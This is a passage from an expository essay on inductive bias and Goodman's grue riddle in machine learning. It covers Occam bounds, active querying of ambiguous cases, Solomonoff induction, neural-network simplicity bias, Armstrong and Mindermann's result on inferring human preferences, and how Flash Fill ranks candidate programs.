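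Instead of using rules, a learner might give each new photograph the label of the most similar old one. Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem" of 1969 shows that similarity depends on a preference too. If every possible set of the eight kinds of photograph counts as a predicate, there are 256 predicates. Any two kinds share 64 of them, both lack 64, and differ on 128. These numbers are the same for every pair, so no two kinds are more alike than any others. The theorem gets its name because, by the same count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

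Similarity appears only when some predicates count for more than others. Counting only the three listed features still doesn't settle the tank case. A north-facing photograph of a tank under cloud matches the sunny tank in two features (tank and direction) and the cloudy forest in two (weather and direction). The learner has to give "tank" extra weight to break the tie.

### How data can make up for a poor prior

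Most learners do favour some rules, and a result called the Occam bound relates the strength of that preference to the number of examples needed. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a form of it that goes back to Anselm Blumer and colleagues in 1987. Suppose that the examples are random draws from the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of cases from which they come, and that the learner adopts whichever consistent rule has the most prior weight. Then about

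m = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples suffice. Here P(h) is the prior weight of the intended rule, ε is the fraction of errors that the user will tolerate on new cases from the same distribution, and δ is the tolerated chance that the learner does worse than this.

A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). For a finite list of rules, Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, completes the argument by multiplying this probability by the length of the list. When rules have unequal weights, we divide the permitted failure probability δ among them in proportion, so that a bad rule g may fit all m examples with probability at most δP(g). This holds when e^(−εm) ≤ δP(g), and solving for m gives the formula with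 g in place of h. The shares add up to at most δ. Since the intended rule h always fits the examples, the rule the learner adopts has at least as much weight as h, so the number of examples calculated from P(h) is enough.

With ε and δ both at 0.05, an intended rule with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, needs about 199 examples. A rule with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs about 1,447. Each halving of the weight adds about 14 examples, so a rule whose prior weight is 90 bits lower needs about seven times as much data but can still be learned.

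The prior doesn't have to be true, because the bound assumes no relation between the prior and the distribution of the data, as McAllester (2003) stresses in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*. His version also allows for rules that misfit some of the examples, but it requires more examples. To keep the true error within 0.05 of the error on the examples, rules with the same two prior weights need about 2,000 and 14,500 examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) extends this reasoning to neural networks, where the storage size of the trained network can be used in place of its prior weight.

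More examples cannot make up for a completely flat prior. With 30 yes/no features there are about 1.07 billion different inputs, and a learner that weights all rules equally gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus 1.07 billion. The Occam bound then requires about 15 billion examples, many more than there are different inputs. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because examples can correct a learner's preference for the wrong rules, but the learner must start by preferring some rules to others.

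An experiment by Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, illustrates how much the bias matters in practice. In one of their tasks, the inputs are strings of 100 bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in ten secret positions is odd or even. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions. Any two of these rules disagree on half of all strings, so a learner that considered only these rules would have a 98 per cent chance of eliminating all but the right one after about fifty random examples. Singhal and colleagues trained a small neural network on 100,000 examples. It fitted all of them but scored only 50.7 per cent on new strings.

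They then gave 100 examples to GPT-5, which had access to software tools and could propose up to five programs, and used another 100 examples to choose the best one. The chosen program scored 100 per cent on new strings. The procedure did equally well on nine of the other twelve tasks, but no better than chance on one that used a cryptographic hash, a function designed to look random. The network had ample data, but it struggled partly with search, since the Occam bound does not provide a method for finding a rule that fits. A later section discusses where the language model's useful preferences come from.

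If quantity of data were the only difficulty, step 3 would look weak, because a machine with alien predicates could still learn human tasks from some extra examples. Aaronson makes a similar point about grue. A language with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words makes "green" longer to express, but usually only by a fixed amount, so he calls grue a "small-n effect" that matters less as learning problems grow. If the fixed amount were 30 bits, the bound would rise by about 416 examples. But Aaronson grants that the choice of words could matter for predicting the colour of future emeralds.

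### Why more emeralds do not help

The Occam bound applies only to new cases drawn from the same distribution as the examples. Aaronson considers this the bound's most serious drawback and compares the learner to an undergraduate who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems.

If every example comes from before t, the training distribution gives probability zero to the cases on which green and grue disagree. The bound concerns error under that distribution, so a learner that adopts grue when the user meant green has an error rate of zero and satisfies the guarantee. The relative weights of the two hypotheses are the same after a billion emeralds as after one. Likewise, if the photographer finds tanks only on sunny days and empty forest only on cloudy ones, a million more photographs will all belong to the top four rows of the table, and the same 16 rules will still fit them.

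Even a few exceptions would change this. If one photograph in a hundred broke the pattern, 299 examples would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one exception. If only one in a million did, the same chance would require about three million examples. But the bound allows errors on rare cases. With ε at 0.05, a rule that is wrong about every cloudy tank can pass if cloudy tanks make up less than 5 per cent of the distribution.

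More data of the same kind therefore removes an ambiguity if and only if the rival rules disagree somewhere in the training distribution. In Ellis and Gulwani's spreadsheet, "first number" and "the year" give different answers on the very next row, so more rows can distinguish them. More emeralds cannot distinguish green from grue. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the "spurious ratio" as the proportion of cases on which a wrong rule agrees with the right one, and when that ratio is 1, no number of examples helps.

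Ratios close to 1 are a practical problem. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (Deng and Varzi, 2019) connects Goodman's riddle with a classifier that seemed to recognise criminals from portraits. Critics found that it was separating people who frowned from people who didn't. More portraits from the same sources would have confirmed the frowning rule. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) makes the general point that more data from the same distribution does not fix such failures. Its remedy uses pairs of nearly identical examples with different labels. For the tank classifier, a pair might be the same clearing under the same cloud, with and without a tank. This works well, but whoever picks the pairs has to realise that the weather must stay the same.

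### Asking about disagreements

A natural reply is that the learner should notice the ambiguity itself. Arbital calls this identifying inductive ambiguities. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Keep a set of rules that fit every label so far.
2. Look for an input on which these rules disagree, including inputs unlike any of the examples.
3. Ask the user to label it. If nobody can, hold back from acting on such inputs.
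4. Discard the rules that the answer contradicts, and repeat until the survivors agree.

The four photographs leave 16 possible rules. Each question about an unlabelled kind of photograph halves that number, so four questions leave one rule. But only four kinds were unlabelled, so the user has now labelled every kind and the learner has generalised nothing. With 30 features, the same method could take about a billion questions.

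Suppose instead that the learner considers only rules that depend on a single feature: "tank", "sunny", "faces north" and their opposites. Two of these six rules, "tank" and "sunny", fit the four examples, and one question about a tank on a cloudy day decides between them. The restriction is an inductive bias, and it saves the learner three questions. If the learner could not ask questions, it would have to leave all four blanks unanswered with or without the restriction.

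A learner that chooses its questions well can need far fewer labels than one given random examples. Chan and Cotterell prove that if every answer supplies at least one bit of information, a rule with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰ needs at most 10 questions, and one with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ at most 100. For the same two weights, the Occam bound gave 199 and 1,447 labelled examples. The learner still needs a stock of unlabelled inputs to choose its questions from. It also ends with the wrong rule if a rival fits every answer and has more prior weight than the intended rule.

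Their tests suggest that this last condition causes problems in practice. The task was to recover 1,114 Python functions from inputs and outputs, with a language model supplying the prior. For five of six small open models, the method was more accurate than letting the model choose its own questions, by up to 22 percentage points. It was less accurate for the sixth. The highest score overall was 41.5 per cent. The models were overconfident. The behaviour they gave the most weight was correct far less often than that weight implied, so the questioning often stopped too early.

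In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) search for inputs on which candidate programs disagree, without limiting the search to a fixed list. In their opening example, Alice wants software to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She edits one picture as a demonstration, but in that picture she is also the only person smiling and the only blonde. Their system, Socrates, analyses the programs still consistent with her edit to find a condition under which many of them must behave differently from one another. It then describes an imaginary photograph that meets the condition and offers up to four answers about who should stay unblurred.

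On 157 tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly, Socrates found the intended program every time. Three rival methods solved between 76 and 86 per cent of the tasks on which Barnaby and colleagues ran them. Most of their failures arose because they compared programs only on a fixed list of inputs and picked one at random when the remaining programs agreed on the whole list. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes such a stopping rule. It can leave a user with a program that matches the intended one on every listed input but differs on others, as "grue" and "green" both fit every emerald examined so far but differ on later ones.

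Other researchers have applied the idea to cases where nobody can list the candidate rules. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues have language models choose the clarifying question expected to provide the most information. The method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains several neural networks that fit the same labels but give different answers on new, unlabelled data. It can therefore cope with a misleading feature that matches the label perfectly, which none of the earlier methods it was compared with could do.

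### Where asking fails

Even if a learner can ask questions, somebody has to choose the set of rules it considers. In the tests of Socrates, the starting set averaged about 390 programs and always included the right one. A real learner's set may lack the intended rule, and then the rules that fit the user's labels may all give the same wrong answer, with nothing to reveal the error. If the set includes every possible rule, those that fit give conflicting answers for every case the user hasn't labelled. Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat the set as a second input to a learning algorithm, alongside the data, and hold that any guarantee for the algorithm is relative to it.

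Arbital describes how a poor set of candidates can lead a learner to the wrong conclusion even when the user answers honestly. Suppose the tank classifier has settled on brightness. To find out how bright a picture must be, it shows the user fields of pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user sees no tank in any of them and keeps answering "no", so the classifier learns that only very bright pictures count. Arbital therefore says the learner should notice when more than one idea is plausible, which is different from locating the exact boundary of the idea it already has.

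Some cases also cannot be shown yet, such as an emerald first examined after t. If dates are recorded, the learner can invent a record of a green stone dated after t and ask the user how to label it. The answer reveals which rule the user meant, which is enough for a labelling task. But if the task is to predict the colours of real stones, the user doesn't know the answer either. If dates are not recorded, the learner cannot pose the question as an example. Socrates gets round this by describing imaginary cases in English, which a language model translates from logic. So the method that searches most widely for disagreements relies on natural language, which examples were supposed to replace.

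### Does asking require a model of the person?

The procedure for the 16 rules contains almost nothing about the user. A program counts rules, shows a photograph and records a yes or a no. Each answer gives at most one bit, so four questions give at most four of the bits in Rohin Shah's accounting. The program can calculate how likely a "yes" is before each question, but it does this by adding up the weights of rules about photographs, without modelling how anyone makes a judgement.

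Human error makes it harder to identify the intended rule. Barnaby and colleagues had 18 computer science students answer questions from Socrates and from its rivals. The students were right 88.5 per cent of the time on multiple-choice questions, but only 64.1 per cent of the time when they had to supply the correct output for an input. If errors are independent, four answers in a row would all be right about 61 per cent of the time on multiple-choice questions and about 17 per cent of the time when students supplied the output. A learner that permanently discards rules because of one answer would often discard the intended one. It needs some estimate of how often people err and which questions they find difficult. Socrates has a crude substitute, a penalty on questions with many logical terms. Even this might count as a human model under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition, though it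 is a very small one and would be of little use for manipulating people.

To choose which ambiguities to raise, a learner also needs some expectation about which ideas people try to communicate. In Arbital's proposal, the learner works out whether the user could have been trying to communicate more than one plausible idea. Without such an expectation, it would have no reason to ask about tanks and sunshine before the compass direction of cloudy tanks. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggests in a comment on the entry that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a human would say about two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar image. He thinks getting it to care about the answer is the harder problem. That may be right, but a system that makes such predictions is very close to Kumar and Garrabrant's own example of a human model. Designers can avoid needing such a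 system by writing a short list of candidate rules themselves, like the six one-feature rules above. The learner then needs no expectations about people, because the designers have already used their own in writing the list.

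## Whether simplicity can choose the rule without human concepts

According to step 3 of the objection, a learner must favour roughly the predicates that humans favour. The most natural reply is that the learner could instead favour the simplest rule that fits the examples. Scientists already do something like this, and the instruction "choose the simplest" doesn't mention humans. If the simplest rule is the one with the shortest computer program, an engineer could follow the instruction without knowing anything about people.

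### Counting the bits

The description length of a rule is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down in a given language. Suppose a small language has 32 symbols, so that each symbol costs 5 bits, and suppose that naming one day out of the 36,525 in a century costs 16 bits. One symbol means "if first examined before". The colour language also has symbols for "green" and "blue", while the grue language has "grue" and "bleen" in their place. Two rules about emeralds then cost:

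| Emeralds are | In the colour language | In the grue language |
|---|---|---|
| green | "green": 5 bits | "if first examined before t, grue, otherwise bleen": 31 bits |
| grue | "if first examined before t, green, otherwise blue": 31 bits | "grue": 5 bits |

If each extra bit halves a rule's prior weight, green has 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times the weight of grue in the colour language. The rival rules for every possible switching date in the century together have less than a thousandth of green's weight. In the grue language, the ratio between green and grue is reversed. A language with all four words would give the two rules equal weight. Every emerald examined before t fits both rules, so these observations don't change the ratio set by the choice of language.

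### Solomonoff's prior and its guarantees

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff extended this idea from toy languages to general-purpose programming. He used a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer U that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) gives some examples. A string of a million zeros has a short program, and so do the first million binary digits of π. A record of a thousand coin tosses is a much shorter string, but usually a program can print it only by spelling it out bit by bit.

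Solomonoff did not keep only the shortest program. His prior gives a string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum covers every program whose output begins with x, cut off where U has read just enough to print x. M(x) is also the probability that U's output begins with x if somebody writes its program by tossing a coin. To find the probability that the next symbol is a, the learner calculates M(xa)/M(x). Short programs dominate the sum, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight.

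This is the universal bias that Lattimore and Hutter proposed as an answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) explains how the bias avoids those theorems. Coin tosses on the program tape make all programs of a given length equally likely, but not all labellings, because regular outputs have shorter programs than irregular ones.

Two theorems support the claim that the choice of U hardly matters. The first is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

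|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

An interpreter is a program that lets U carry out V's instructions. With an interpreter in front of it, V's shortest program for a string also prints that string on U. The combined program is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. A badly chosen language therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to the shortest program.

The second theorem limits the learner's errors. If a rule of K bits generates an endless sequence and the learner predicts each symbol before seeing it, the probabilities it gives to wrong symbols add up to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K, over the whole sequence. This follows because the learner's probability for the true sequence never falls below the rule's prior weight, 2^(−K), and is the product of the probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on that it gives to the correct symbols. Since 1 − q is never more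 than −ln q, the probabilities given to wrong symbols add up to at most −ln 2^(−K), which is K ln 2.

In the toy case, if all emeralds are green, a learner with the colour language has a total error of at most 3.5, and a learner with the grue language has a total error of at most 21.5. The difference is small over an endless future, and a single emerald can correct the second learner. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) used a version of grue that switched in 2020, and the first green emerald found after that date refuted it.

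### Why a handful of examples remains undecided

The error bound applies to a learner that sees the right answer after every prediction. Someone who types three examples into a spreadsheet and has the software fill in the rest won't supply those answers. The bound also limits only the total, so all the errors may fall on the cases that matter. Hutter acknowledges that after a fixed number of observations, the bound gives no guarantee about the next one.

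Invariance has a similar limit. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, points out that invariance falls far short of showing that two machines make the same predictions. Sterkenburg says that, for two fixed machines, the n-th roots of the probabilities they give to a sequence of length n converge. The n-th root is a kind of average probability per symbol. If the two probabilities differ by a factor of 2²⁶, as in the toy case, the averages can differ by a factor of six after 10 symbols, but by less than 2 per cent after 1,000. Two machines can therefore agree closely on average and still disagree completely about one symbol, such as the colour of the first emerald after t.

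How large a constant is acceptable is also a matter of judgement. Hutter counts 100, and perhaps even 2³⁰, as a constant "of reasonable size". In the toy case, 26 bits were enough to reverse the preference between green and grue. Müller observes that the choice of machine can give the next symbol practically any probability between zero and one.

Even on an ordinary machine, Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to rules that resemble grue. Suppose a learner has seen n ravens, all black. Its probability that the next raven is not black is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability is larger when n has a short description. Hutter notes that such a learner would give doomsday a higher probability on day 2²⁰ than on a comparable day with no simple description. He finds this odd but not absurd, since people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The error bound prevents these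 probabilities from being too high too often.

In his 2009 paper, Hutter lists grue among the problems he has argued Solomonoff's theory overcomes, but he admits that his arguments are probably not yet enough to convince the scientific world. The most relevant result in the 2007 paper is that if a short program translates one way of describing hypotheses into another, the translation changes their prior weights by at most a constant factor. A short program can translate between green and grue, so the result limits how much a strange vocabulary can distort the prior weights. It doesn't settle the dispute about emeralds before t, because that dispute is entirely over a constant factor.

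According to Hutter, the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest, is how to formally identify "natural" universal machines. Müller thinks no correct choice exists even in principle, and connects this with Goodman's riddle. His theory of physics keeps only the predictions that are the same for every machine. A user who wants the next row of a spreadsheet filled in needs an answer even when it depends on the choice of machine.

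In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Sven Neth shows that two defences of Solomonoff's theory conflict. Defenders answer the complaint that the theory depends on an arbitrary machine by saying that different priors converge as data accumulate. They answer the complaint that no computer can calculate the theory's prior exactly by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge. Any learner that engineers can build is an approximation, so they cannot count on more data to make up for an odd choice of machine.

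In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Hutter and Samuel Rathmanner accept that for any continuation of a short string of data, some machine predicts it. They propose putting prior knowledge in front of the data so that the learner no longer predicts from a short string. Hutter had earlier suggested using all of scientific knowledge. This is sensible advice for a scientist, but it doesn't help someone who wants to keep human concepts out, because people wrote down that knowledge using the predicates the learner was supposed to manage without. A long recording from instruments might work instead if the world itself favours certain predicates, which a later section discusses.

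Even if everyone agreed on a language, a preference for simplicity could rule out many absurd hypotheses and still choose the wrong ordinary one, because the rule a user has in mind is often not the simplest that fits. In Ellis and Gulwani's spreadsheet, "always print 1993" is the shortest consistent program in most languages after one row, and after two rows "last number" is still shorter than any definition of a year. In the tank classifier example, "bright pixels" is likewise simpler than the intended rule.

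### Attempts to break the tie

Several philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a difference between green and grue that doesn't depend on the speaker's vocabulary. Aaronson looks for it in how description lengths grow. Suppose each case consists of n bits, and consider how the number of bits a language needs to describe the hardest rule in some family grows with n. Replacing "green" with "grue" in the vocabulary usually adds only the fixed amount mentioned earlier, and at worst it multiplies the lengths by a constant, so it doesn't turn growth like n² into growth like 2ⁿ.

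Differences of that size arise only between languages with different expressive power, such as one that lets expressions be nested to any depth and one that stops at two levels. Aaronson imagines someone who has never met differential equations and has to use a huge table of their solutions. To this person, Newton's mechanics would seem as clumsy as Ptolemy's epicycles, and learning new names for things would not help. On this view, simplicity is partly objective, but the objective part does not decide between green and grue.

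The objection is that a user has a single task of a fixed size. The constant may also be large. If a learner with an alien vocabulary needed 10,000 extra bits to define "the year", the Occam bound would rise by about 139,000 examples at an error tolerance of 5 per cent. Aaronson thinks the puzzle of why grue goes "against the grain of the world" is mainly about the world, so that no analysis of language will solve it.

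In 1990 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical test for natural properties. In a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness and time, a natural property occupies a convex region, which means that any point between two points of the region is also in the region. Green passes the test because any shade between two greens is green at whatever time it appears. Grue fails because a greenish thing seen soon after t is not grue, even though it lies between two grue things, a green one seen just before t and a blue one seen long after t.

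But a space with grue and bleen as its dimensions would make grue convex and split green in two, so the result depends on which dimensions are used. Gärdenfors took his dimensions largely from human perception, and a designer who copied them would be supplying information about people.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to fix the dimensions by what instruments can measure directly. He assumes that a single direct measurement always gives a central value with a convex range of error around it. A thermometer may read 20 degrees give or take one, but no single reading gives "either about 20 or about 30". If somebody measures an emerald's colour close to the switching date, the uncertainties in wavelength and time form a box on a chart of colour against time. On a chart with grue and bleen in place of the colours, the same box breaks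 into two pieces, because part of it falls before the date and part after.

One objection is that somebody might build an instrument that detects grue directly, like the one Putnam imagined. Scorzato replies that such an instrument would either have a larger range of error, which would make the grue theory less accurate, or respond to some new physical quantity. In the second case, the theory would need extra assumptions, because it would still need the ordinary quantities to describe things that stay green across the date. He concludes that speakers can choose which words are basic, but not what they can measure.

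Scorzato says that convexity alone does not settle which theories are good. As a test it is too strict, since quantum physics relies on quantities that nobody can measure, and too lax, since a crude law with a long list of exceptions may use only convex quantities. He combines it with description length, defining a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation. An alternative formulation counts only if it is logically equivalent and allows the same measurements with the same precision. This blocks the old trick of defining a symbol Ξ to stand for all the errors of a theory and then writing the whole theory as "Ξ = 0", because Ξ usually has no direct measurement with a convex range of error.

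For emeralds this asymmetry is real, and it comes more from physics than from grammar. It helps much less with the tasks that users set, because a camera records tanks and sunshine equally well, and "last number" and "the year" depend on the same digits. Human choices also re-enter in two ways. Scientists rarely calculate the shortest formulation, so Scorzato allows them to estimate it from how the theory is worded in ordinary scientific language. He also notes that past theories influence which features people record. Long after t, for example, nobody can tell whether an emerald is grue unless somebody wrote down when it was first seen.

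Oliver Schulte, in *Means-Ends Epistemology* (1999), counted changes of mind instead of bits. Suppose either that all emeralds are green, or that they are green up to some date and blue from then on, with one possibility for every date. The learner must eventually settle on the truth, whichever it is. A learner that projects green changes its mind at most once, when it sees a blue emerald.

A learner that has seen only green emeralds may at some point predict a switch to blue on a particular date. If the emeralds stay green, it must eventually replace this prediction with "all green", which is one change. A blue emerald could still turn up later and force a second. So only learners that never predict a switch in advance are guaranteed to change their prediction at most once. Translating the possibilities into the language of grue and bleen relabels them but leaves the number of changes the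 same, so the result holds in every language.

David Chart replied in 2000 that Schulte's result depends on which alternatives the learner takes seriously. The result requires many possible switching dates. If the only alternatives are "all green" and one version of grue, a learner can start with either and change its mind at most once. A different list of alternatives can favour grue. Suppose we define grue using a fixed date c, and the alternatives are that all emeralds are grue, or that they are grue up to some date s and bleen from then on. This list includes "all green", as the case where s equals c, but by Schulte's reasoning the learner should now project grue.

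The new list looks contrived in English because most of its members involve a stretch of blue that begins or ends at c, but Schulte's list looks equally contrived to a speaker of the grue language. Schulte answered that deciding what to take seriously is a different question from deciding what to believe. That is fair, but anyone who wants a machine to learn a task has to answer both. Like the error bound, the argument also assumes a learner that keeps seeing emeralds and can correct itself.

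### What neural networks find simple

Unlike Solomonoff's prior, neural networks are used in practice, and they have a measurable bias toward simple functions. A common way to measure it is to set a network's weights at random and record which function it computes. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis did this in 2018 with small networks that take seven yes/no inputs. Those inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 followed by 38 zeros. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost never happen if all were equally likely. The researchers wrote out each function's 128 answers as a string and estimated its complexity by how well the string compressed. The frequent functions were simple, and many orders of magnitude more probable than typical complex ones.

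Valle-Pérez and Louis extended this work with Chris Mingard and Henry Rees in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They varied the spread of the random weights, which moves a network between an ordered regime with a strong simplicity bias and a chaotic one with a weaker bias. Using only the random networks, they could accurately predict which functions the trained networks would learn. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with complexity, and they found that the bias of ordinary networks counteracts this growth. Networks with that bias generalised well when the target function was simple.

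The simplicity bias depends on design choices. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Damien Teney and colleagues traced much of it to the activation function, a standard component that each unit applies to its input. They used a training procedure to search for better activation functions. On image tasks, the search returned nearly the standard function. On tabular data, some numerical prediction tasks and data with misleading shortcuts, it found functions that biased the network towards more complex solutions and improved its performance.

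What counts as simple for a network also depends on its inputs. Suppose every stone is green or blue, and a network receives two bits for each, one for "green" and one for "examined before t". To compute "green" it copies the first bit. To compute "grue" it must check whether the two bits are equal, which a network with a single layer of weights cannot do. If an engineer replaces the "green" bit with a "grue" bit, the network can copy "grue" but must compute "green" by comparing the bits. This is Goodman's reversal, and the engineer's choice of inputs determines which rule is simpler. In practice the inputs are often pixels, and ordinary digital cameras record three bands of light chosen to suit human colour vision.

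What is simple for a network can also differ from what is simple for a programmer. In the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, a program for the odd-or-even rule needed little more than the names of ten positions, about 44 bits. The neural network failed to learn the rule, though partly because the search was hard. So the success of neural networks is evidence that many useful tasks are simple by the standards of the networks people build, but not that any standard of simplicity is independent of the people who chose the design, the inputs and the tasks.

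### When the simplest account of a person is the wrong one

In the emerald case, simplicity gives the right answer once somebody has chosen a sensible language. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem where a sensible language is not enough. A machine has to infer what a person wants by watching them. Because people make mistakes, it has to infer both the person's goals and their errors.

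Armstrong and Mindermann write π for the person's policy, which is what the person does in every situation. A reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and bias. The pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the machine's favor, that it already knows the whole of π, so it has nothing left to learn from observation. Every reward function still belongs to a pair that fits, because some planner turns it into π.

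Three of the pairs that fit are absurd as descriptions of a human being:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless of the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what π prescribes, and always chooses the best action.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what π prescribes, and always chooses the worst action.

All three are about as short as any pair that fits can be. Running the planner on the reward in a pair that fits produces π, so no such pair can be much shorter than π. Each absurd pair consists of π and a few extra instructions. A preference for short descriptions therefore ranks all three at or near the top.

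The realistic pair has its own rival. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The new pair describes a person who wants the reverse of what the real person wants and errs in the reverse way. Observing behaviour cannot distinguish the two pairs, and description length barely can, because the new pair's description is only about two minus signs longer. The machine could therefore end up like the system with the flipped sign in Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example, without any fault in its code.

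Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the realistic pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a realistic pair, but the argument from the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

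As with grue, rival hypotheses fit all the evidence, and a simple translation turns one into the other. However, an emerald examined after t can separate green from grue, while here the machine has already seen everything the person would ever do. A change of vocabulary also reverses the ranking of green and grue, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds in any language where operations such as reversing a sign are short. A language that writes the realistic pair as a single symbol would escape the result, but one would already have to know the pair to design it.

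The theorem does not affect tasks where the user only wants the machine to reproduce a pattern of outputs, because the machine then needs the policy but not the reasons behind it. The difficulty starts when the examples contain mistakes. Suppose a user extracting years from citations types "1939" where the text has "1993". The entry could come from a user who wants years and slipped once, or from one who wants years except in this row. The exception takes about the same number of bits whether the machine records it as part of the goal or as an error. People would immediately call it a slip. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from judgements like this that humans share assumptions about one another that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observing behaviour. They hope a small set of these assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

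## Where human knowledge enters systems that learn programs from examples

According to step 4 of the objection, a prior favouring human predicates can come only from information about humans. One way to check this is to trace where a working system's preferences came from. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since the 2013 version, completes a column after the user types one or two examples. It suits this check because its designers built its preferences as separate parts. Microsoft later turned the technology into PROSE, a software library for building similar tools.

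Newer systems use language models, whose preferences among programs are much harder to analyze. *ValiAssist* (2026), a paper on software for programming teachers, points out that each system still needs a way to choose among the programs that fit the examples.

### The expert on the help forum

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) reports a study of online forums where Excel users asked experts for help. Most users described what they wanted by giving examples. One wanted to extract the ten-digit number from rows such as "John DOE 3 Data [TS]865-000-0000 - - 453442-00 06-23-2009".

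The expert first suggested taking the 12 characters after the closing bracket, which failed on a row without brackets. The expert then suggested finding the first hyphen and taking three characters to its left and eight to its right, but this failed on a row containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The third rule matched groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, and the user was satisfied. As Gulwani points out, the expert could also have required the characters to be digits, or the first three to be 865. These different rules might well have given the same results as the third on every row the user had.

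Gulwani designed the software to take over the expert's job. An exchange with the expert could last for days, but the software had to finish in seconds, so it needed preferences among possible programs that were at least as good as the expert's.

### How Flash Fill chooses a program

The first part is a small programming language. Its programs build the output from pieces, each either fixed text or a stretch of the input between two positions. They can locate a position by counting characters or by looking for a pattern, such as "just after the second hyphen". The patterns consist of tokens, such as runs of digits, capital letters or spaces, and individual punctuation marks. The language also has simple loops and conditions.

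A program receives only the text in its own row, so its output cannot depend on the row's position in the sheet. This language therefore cannot express a rule such as "the year until row 500, and the first number after that". The restriction excludes one family of grue-like rules before any ranking takes place, without using any fact about people's interests.

Next, the software finds every program in the language that fits the examples, and there are usually very many. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, list five ways to extract "706" from "425-706-7709", including "the second number" and "whatever lies between the first hyphen and the last". The software can handle so many programs because each piece of the output can be produced independently of the others. If an output has ten pieces and each can arise in 100 ways, the software stores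 1,000 options, which together represent 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, programs. When the user gives a second example, the software keeps only the programs that fit both.

Flash Fill then ranks these programs and runs the top-ranked one on the remaining rows. Gulwani, Harris and Singh based the early ranking, a list of preferences, on Occam's razor. It favoured programs with fewer pieces, patterns over counted positions, and broad classes of characters over narrow ones. It also favoured copying text from the input over printing fixed text, because fixed text is unlikely to appear in the input by chance.

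According to Ellis and Gulwani, Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from one example. In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) used machine learning to train a new ranking and tested it on more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and the help forums. The trained ranking needed an average of 1.48 examples per task, compared with 4.17 for the hand-written one, and a single example was enough for 74 per cent of the tasks. They credit the trained ranking with making Flash Fill usable for millions of people.

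### Why "Oliver" became "Do. Oliver"

Even a carefully tuned ranking can fail on a trivial task. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* describes a user who has a column of professors' first names and wants "Dr." in front of each one. The user types "Dr. Rebecca" beside "Rebecca", and PROSE then turns "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver".

PROSE had chosen a program that printed "D", copied the first letter of the name in lower case, and then printed a full stop, a space and the name. For Rebecca, the copied letter is an "r", so the output is "Dr. Rebecca". This program contains one fewer character of fixed text than the intended one, and the ranking penalised fixed text. Ellis and Gulwani relate that penalty to the general preference for short descriptions. The engineers had also tuned PROSE to favour programs that copy the beginning of the input, because users very often want that. Together,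 the two preferences placed this program above the intended one in the ranking.

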